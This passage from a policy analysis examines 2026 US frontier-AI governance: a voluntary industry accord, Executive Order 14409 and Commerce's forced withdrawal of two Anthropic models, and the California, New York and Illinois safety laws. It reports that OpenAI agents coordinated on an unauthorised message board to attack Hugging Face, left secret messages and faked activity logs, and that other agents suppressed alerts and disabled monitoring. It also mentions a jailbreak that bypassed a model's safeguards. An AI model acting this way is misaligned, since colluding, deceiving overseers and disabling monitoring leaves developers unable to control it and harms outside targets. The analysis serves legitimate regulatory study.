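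The practices do not address the complaint about non-compliance. The ninth practice is to notify the government, but a company may decline, and it will be most tempted to do so when the incident is embarrassing and nobody outside has noticed. The agencies also advise each company to set its own criteria for severity, and they list severity scores as a subject for future work. Until then, one company could honestly record a break-in as minor when another would record the same break-in as serious.

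### Evaluators inside the companies

The best evidence that signatories have acted on the accord is about outside assessment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Company | Evaluators | Access | Company's control over publication |
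|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six staff from METR | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

These terms are a large improvement on 2025, when Stelling and colleagues found no company that promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. They also go further than the accord, which doesn't provide for publishing anything. A company could use its remaining powers well or badly. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to request a delay when a report describes an unrepaired security flaw, because criminals could read it too. Requesting a delay to hold back an unwelcome finding until after a product launch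 would be much less defensible. An evaluator could make abuse easier to spot by stating in each report how much the company had removed and how long a delay it had requested.

It is hard to say how much of this the accord caused. Anthropic announced METR's access 16 days after Trump signed the accord, which is very little time to negotiate such an arrangement from scratch. The company's July policy already allowed outside reviewers to publish their criticisms. The breaches probably had at least as much influence as the accord.

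Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank all year. The comparison fits METR's access but not its power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices and fine it if it refuses. METR can only publish its findings, or leave and explain why. No law requires either company to keep the evaluators if their reports begin to hurt its business.

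Because METR works at both companies, each can also learn from METR's reports whether its rival is taking precautions. Two cautious competitors would need that kind of assurance before either held back. But a blind spot in METR's methods would affect both companies. OpenAI reduces its own risk by also using three other organisations.

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have more to change under the accord than Anthropic and OpenAI do. The accord sets no deadline, so a company that had done nothing to comply by December would not yet have clearly broken its commitment.

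## Executive Order 14409 and government access before release

On 2 June 2026, almost four months before the accord, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the US government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that the public was already using. American developers do not formally need permission to release a model, but critics on both the left and right now argue that the largest developers need it in practice.

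### What the order provides

The order applies to "covered frontier models", a term it doesn't define. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold for coverage. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

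The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

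Clause 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but does not affect any power that Congress gave them in other laws. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* overstated the clause by reporting that it forbids agencies to impose these requirements.

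An earlier draft of the order put the period at 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that the review would slow American companies in their race with China. Some also worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

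The NSA's role is a change from earlier practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in May. The institute thought a few weeks' notice to CAISI would be enough, with no new law. The NSA presumably knows more about hacking than CAISI, but an intelligence agency is less likely to publish what it finds. Civilian testers may be publishing less too. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described reports that the administration had told a Commerce-affiliated evaluation body to stop issuing public reports on leading models.

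### The withdrawal and the limited release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions, and the models return on 1 July |
| 8 July | The administration reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
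| 31 July | Officials date the finished framework |
| 4 August | They tell companies that they won't publish it |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release the framework to a non-profit that sued for it |

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Commerce told the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed in September to obtain the framework. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

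The two sides disagree about how dangerous Fable was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbreak could bypass Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without one. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

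Commerce's letter gave no specific details of the danger, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts. The quick reversal fits either a false alarm or a problem that Anthropic fixed.

In OpenAI's case, the government issued no formal order. The company said it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request and had told the government which partners would take part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to get the model to more people.

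### How an export control can stop a domestic release

An export control sounds as though it should affect only foreign sales. It reached American users in four steps:

1. Congress lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive technology.
2. Commerce can impose that requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, with no public consultation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
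3. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
4. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign nationals can comply only by cutting off everyone.

Steps 1 and 2 are well established, but lawyers dispute whether step 3 applies to someone who types a question into a chatbot. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

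| Target | Why it might count as an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | They may contain information needed to build or use a controlled item | The letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Access to the running model | A user could collect enough answers to train a copy | Commerce has not usually treated potential access as a release |

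Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the third theory a "considerable stretch". Commerce explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with enough effort. Copying a model from its answers is similarly laborious. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

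The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted nationals of every foreign country. Commerce has a better argument under another provision it cited, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But that provision doesn't settle what counts as an export.

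Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory plausible, at least on its face, while *Harvard Law Review* calls it "novel and uncertain". Commerce's strongest theory, a control on the weights, would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, but not the public's access. Commerce needed one of its weaker theories to shut down the service.

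Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which reduced the pressure for a quick ruling. Until a court or Congress settles whether such directives are lawful, any company that receives a similar letter will have to decide within hours whether to obey it.

### Voluntary review or licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner points out that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because the British government's AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable before launch.

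In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner of the Center for American Progress argues at greater length that no single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and has a say in when everyone else does. After seeing Fable become unavailable in a single evening, a developer would treat a polite request as an implicit threat. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, and it broadened the launch after officials approved.

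Some conservatives and libertarians agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary approval system from the start. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

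The administration says that review is voluntary and that the export control was a separate response to an emergency. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the White House was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. The legal part of the administration's argument is sound, because no clause in the order compels a developer to submit a model. Just Security also argues that the administration could not lawfully have required preclearance without a statute.

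The June directive is also an imperfect example of punishment for refusing review, because the framework didn't exist yet and Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government before launch. Sacks complained that Anthropic refused a later request. Even so, "voluntary" is a poor description of a system in which a company can follow the official procedure, decline an informal request and lose its product that evening. The critics' label describes the position of the leading developers fairly well, although a true licence would come with stated requirements.

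### What informal power gains and loses

The main advantage of informal power is speed. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, criminals could have used it throughout a month of hearings. Informal power also lags less than a fixed rule, because officials can respond to whatever a new model turns out to do. They can also change their minds quickly, as Commerce did after 18 days.

The June directive had the opposite weakness to the September accord. Officials could impose a drastic penalty, but they had not published what a company had to do to avoid it.

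This affects whether the penalty encourages caution. In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm gains 1 by rushing instead of testing, whatever its rival does. Suppose the government might force a firm to withdraw its model, lowering its payoff by *p*. The chance of this is *a* if the firm rushes and *b* if it tests. Testing is the better choice only if (*a* − *b*)*p* is greater than 1.

If *p* is 10, *a* is 30% and *b* is 25%, testing lowers a firm's expected penalty by only 0.5, so both firms still rush despite the heavy penalty. If clear criteria cut the careful firm's risk to 5%, testing lowers the expected penalty by 2.5, and both firms test. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's experience suggests that *b* is well above zero. A government that wants more testing could do more by reducing careful companies' risk of sanctions than by making the sanctions harsher.

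#### Published criteria

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is a strange gap in a pre-release review, because a developer can switch off a closed model after release but can't recall copies of an open one.

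The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret, since developers could train a model to do well on known questions and attackers might learn from them. But it could still publish its rule for choosing which models to test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, to tell developers whether to expect a review. The screen would need regular updates, or it would go out of date like the compute thresholds in earlier laws.

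The administration has refused to publish even the framework's text. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials had declined to produce key documents despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

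- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that it had derived the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. The second is a fair objection to naming customers, but not to releasing the rules. The national security exemption is for classified information, and in August a White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, adding "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified it since then.

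The messages to companies are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework.

#### Appeal and equal treatment

A company that disagrees with an export directive can sue, but its model may no longer be competitive by the time the case is decided. Contesting a finding is also hard without seeing the evidence, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts.

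Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the directive. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and the dispute over Fable could have arisen with a company they liked. But if the government had published criteria, it could have pointed to the threshold Fable crossed and explained why rival models had not.

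Small developers have a different complaint. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meetings saw the framework but others did not. Semafor found that companies outside the meetings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. In this case, secrecy makes a voluntary scheme less effective, whether or not it is also unfair.

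A statute could set criteria and grant a right of appeal while allowing emergency action. Conner proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Some bills in Congress would go further and require pre-release access.

### Whether 30 days is enough

Thirty days is long enough to find serious flaws, but might not be long enough to fix them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that METR spent three weeks attacking an Anthropic system that monitors the company's models for misbehaviour, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them when Axios reported the exercise in September.

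It is much harder to show that a model has no serious flaws. Before Anthropic launched Fable, the company, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours over a period of weeks trying to defeat its safeguards. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. Officials learned of the narrower jailbreak that alarmed them after the launch. More testing might have uncovered it, but a product with hundreds of millions of users will always face more attempts than a test team can make.

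Investigating one known failure can also take more than a month. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another independent organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. According to Protect Democracy, the findings were published roughly six weeks after the incident. The evaluators may not have needed all that time, and they were reconstructing an attack rather than testing a new model. But a government team that found something similar on day 20 would be very unlikely to understand it by day 30.

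Automated hacking tests are the easiest to fit into the 30-day window, because a computer can often check the results and testers can run many at once. Long trials with people are the hardest, as Anthropic's experience with biological risk showed. The order's focus on cyber capabilities therefore makes 30 days more realistic, but it also leaves out other dangers. Even for cyber, Vinh Nguyen argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the hardest provision to carry out is the one for deciding which models are covered.

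Officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves less time to correct a problem that requires retraining. Earlier access to unfinished versions, followed by a short check of the final one, would help.

The original 90 days would have allowed more of this work but put developers at a considerable disadvantage. At METR's latest estimated rate, the time horizons of leading models grow by about 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90. A company that waited three months could launch a model well behind its competitors' newest models, especially if those competitors had not volunteered for review.

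The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. Thirty days gives agencies and infrastructure operators a useful head start on repairing their software before a powerful hacking model becomes widely available, but it is too short to certify that a new kind of agent is safe. The order also doesn't say what should happen if the testers are still worried on the last day.

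## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. Each developer still chooses most of the content, but a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks state law. These laws set public duties and fairly small fines, roughly the opposite of the June directive against Anthropic, which combined a severe penalty with unpublished criteria.

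California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both use California's template.

### How SB 53 works

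The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would be exempt from them, however capable its model.

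*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold. Analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer's location doesn't matter if people in the state can use its model.

SB 53 is concerned with *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

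- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

#### What companies publish

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

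Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

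Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

#### What they report within 15 days

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident qualify:

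- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

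These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without naming companies.

#### Whistleblowers and penalties

A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

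The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who notices a badly sealed test environment may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, would still apply to the engineer, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous test environment may not be illegal.

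Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on how serious the violation is. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its safety practices, or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no fine under it for ignoring them.

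SB 53 therefore has a stated duty, a body that can enforce it and a consequence for violations. Detection is the weakest part because the law gives officials no new right to inspect companies, so the state depends on what companies report and what their employees are willing to disclose.

### What New York and Illinois changed

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
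| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

California and New York require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One small difference in wording could become important. New York's bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, a phrase that California's law does not include.

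New York also has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its decision.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. The office can write rules, and a developer needs its agreement to send internal risk assessments less often than every three months. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees to cover the office's costs, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that they could already register. The act has no section on whistleblowers.

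An earlier version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Lawmakers cut both maximums by 90%.

Illinois made the largest addition when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's requirement that large developers pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Earlier attempts to require audits had failed in California and New York. SB 1047 and an earlier draft of SB 53 both included audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature passed an audit clause but dropped it after months of negotiation, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights,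 2026).

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why a legal duty to be audited could be useful. METR and Redwood Research could examine the breach only because OpenAI gave them access, and they accepted its conditions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they looked only at activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor, even if they object to the auditor's questions.

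But the auditor will check whether the company met its own standards, as the NYU centre explains. If the framework contains a weak standard, the company can pass the audit by meeting it.

### How the design handles lag

A legislature that wrote specific safety tests into a statute would have to amend the statute whenever those tests became too easy. SB 53 avoids this by requiring companies to have a risk framework but letting them decide what goes in it. If a model develops a new dangerous ability, its developer can add a threshold for it the next day. Anthropic revised its framework eight times in under two years, which shows how quickly a company can make such changes when it wants to.

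*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. They may lock in a bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 deals with this by letting companies design their own precautions and requiring them to disclose the evidence, which the state can use to check their claims and write better laws later.

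This design keeps a framework current only if the company wants to update it. The annual review does little to make a reluctant company do so, because the law requires updates only "as appropriate". The legislature also set some details itself, including the computing threshold and the list of reportable incidents, and these can go out of date as in any other statute.

The list of incidents did not cover the first major case, which arose within eight months of SB 53 taking effect. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. So OpenAI's disclosure of the attack was voluntary, at least under SB 53.

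The first three kinds of incident didn't apply because nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to test hacking skills. To exclude the attack, officials would need to argue that it didn't show a *materially* greater risk of catastrophe. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable as a general rule, but in this incident some 700 agents attacked another company.

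A spokesperson for Newsom replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the attack. The legislature would have to change that definition on its own initiative.

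New York copied California's four kinds of incident. If its officials interpret them as California's did, a developer wouldn't have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, so the 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply. New York is better placed to correct the problem because its office can recommend changes to any part of the act in annual reports starting in 2028.

### Whether companies will promise less

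A fine for breaking a promise gives companies a reason to make weaker promises. In another analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledges that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company could address outside assessment by writing that it "may ask independent experts to review its models", a commitment that would be almost impossible to break. A rival that wrote "we will not release a model until independent experts have reviewed it" would risk a penalty whenever it rushed a release.

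The evidence that this has happened is suggestive at best. xAI dropped its numerical thresholds and its promise of external testing in August 2025, when SB 53 was close to becoming law but still unsigned. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and its new policy added commitments, such as regular risk reports, that a company trying to minimise its legal exposure would have left out. Stelling and colleagues could test the objection better by grading the frameworks again and checking whether firm promises had turned into "may consider".

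Companies can also limit their legal exposure by keeping two documents, a cautious one to meet the law and a more ambitious one for the public. OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework. A court might have to decide whether the more ambitious document is binding. OpenAI still could not make false statements about either one, because SB 53 prohibits misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

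The law limits how far a company can weaken its framework. The framework must cover all ten subjects, and the company must publicly justify material changes, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do in 2025. A large developer that released a model without a report on its test results, as happened with Grok 4, would now violate the law. But companies have 30 days to publish a change, so one could loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change a few weeks later.

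How much detail the states demand will probably matter more than any of these provisions. The Carnegie study lists the level of detail among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail." A demanding minimum would leave companies less room for vague promises, but the office would have to keep the rule up to date.

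### Alleged breaches and enforcement so far

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation of a violation. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported Sam Altman as saying that the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, a level that requires extra safeguards.

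An accusation like this could have led only to bad publicity under the 2023 White House commitments. SB 53 lets the attorney general take it to court, and the attorney general has to show only that the framework required a particular step and that OpenAI didn't take it, not that the model harmed anyone. A private group such as the Midas Project can't bring the case itself, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

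At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies' frameworks and transparency reports are public, but SB 53 doesn't provide the access needed to check whether employees follow the frameworks.

The Hugging Face attack led to California's most serious action. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, Boone reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the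 Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem found at every major laboratory.

The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. This may be because SB 53 offers only a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct. A breach of SB 53 could still support the case indirectly, since the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

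The complaint also suggests that SB 53's reporting rules may miss a lot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with information already public. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Even if all of these incidents were minor, a regulator trying to prevent a serious one would want to know about them.

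One incident Bonta raised seems closer to what the legislature meant to cover. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 would cover this if the agents did it by deceiving OpenAI outside a test and if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### Whether a $1 million fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of punishment multiplied by the fine is greater than the gain from the breach:

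*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for the full duties, takes in about $1.37 million a day, so it would earn back a $1 million fine in less than 18 hours. If the chance of being fined were one in four, the expected cost would be $250,000, or less than four and a half hours of revenue.

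The comparison makes the fine look weaker than it is, because revenue overstates what a company gains from a breach. Much of that revenue pays for computers and staff. A company that delays a new product also keeps selling its existing ones, and some customers will buy the new one later.

Suppose that skipping a promised test lets this developer release a model a week early. The new model adds 10% to its revenue that week, and the company keeps 40% of the extra money as profit. These percentages are invented, but they give a more realistic gain:

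7 × $1.37 million × 0.10 × 0.40 ≈ $384,000

A $1 million fine now deters the breach if the chance of punishment is above about 38%. A one-in-four chance is still too low. But the limit applies to each violation, so a company that skipped the test and then falsely claimed to have done it could face $2 million in fines. At that one-in-four chance, the expected fine would be $500,000, which is enough to deter the breach.

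With the same percentages, a larger developer with $20 billion in revenue would gain about $15 million from the week, so it would skip the test even if a $1 million fine were certain. That fine exceeds the gain only for developers with less than about $1.3 billion in revenue. The threshold rises to about $3.9 billion for the $3 million maximum that New York and Illinois allow for repeat violations. A fixed limit therefore has the most effect on the smallest companies the law covers. The European Union avoids this problem by letting its fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover.

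The real gain could also be higher than in the example, if releasing a week before a rival wins customers who stay for years.

Fines are only part of what a developer risks. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so a court could still order a developer to surrender what it gained by breaking them. Bonta is seeking an order of this kind. A judge could also order a company to stop a risky kind of testing, which might cost it far more than $1 million. If a court finds that a company lied about safety, corporate customers may avoid it, and employees with offers from rivals may leave. These losses are hard to estimate, but for the largest developers they probably matter more than the fine.

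A state can change the chance of punishment, *p*, more easily than it can change a company's reputation. Audits and whistleblowers both raise *p*. In the example, raising *p* from 25% to 50% would deter the smaller developer without changing the fine. It would make little difference to the $20 billion company, because the fine is too small for a company of that size.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

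Congress considered barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years but rejected the proposal in July 2025, as the California Attorney General's Office noted. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that tries to limit state AI laws. IAPP says its methods include Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that states could lose broadband money that Congress had already approved.

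An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override it by law, or a court would have to strike it down. New York finished amending the RAISE Act in March 2026 and Illinois passed SB 315 that summer, despite the threat to funding. As of November 2026, California was still applying SB 53, and the other two laws were due to take effect on schedule.

A developer can write one framework for all three state laws and report incidents by New York's earlier deadline. This makes the three laws a poor example of the problem raised by supporters of federal pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state ones. These supporters object that companies would have to follow different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, also call the state laws an "emerging patchwork". The objection would be stronger if other states adopted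 laws that conflicted with these three.

SB 53 does not apply where Congress pre-empts it. California and New York can also let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A federal "guidance document" can also qualify. In California, a company that chose this option would break state law if it ignored the guidance, so a voluntary federal document would become binding on it. The incident practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October probably wouldn't qualify, because they let each company decide how serious an incident is.

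## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

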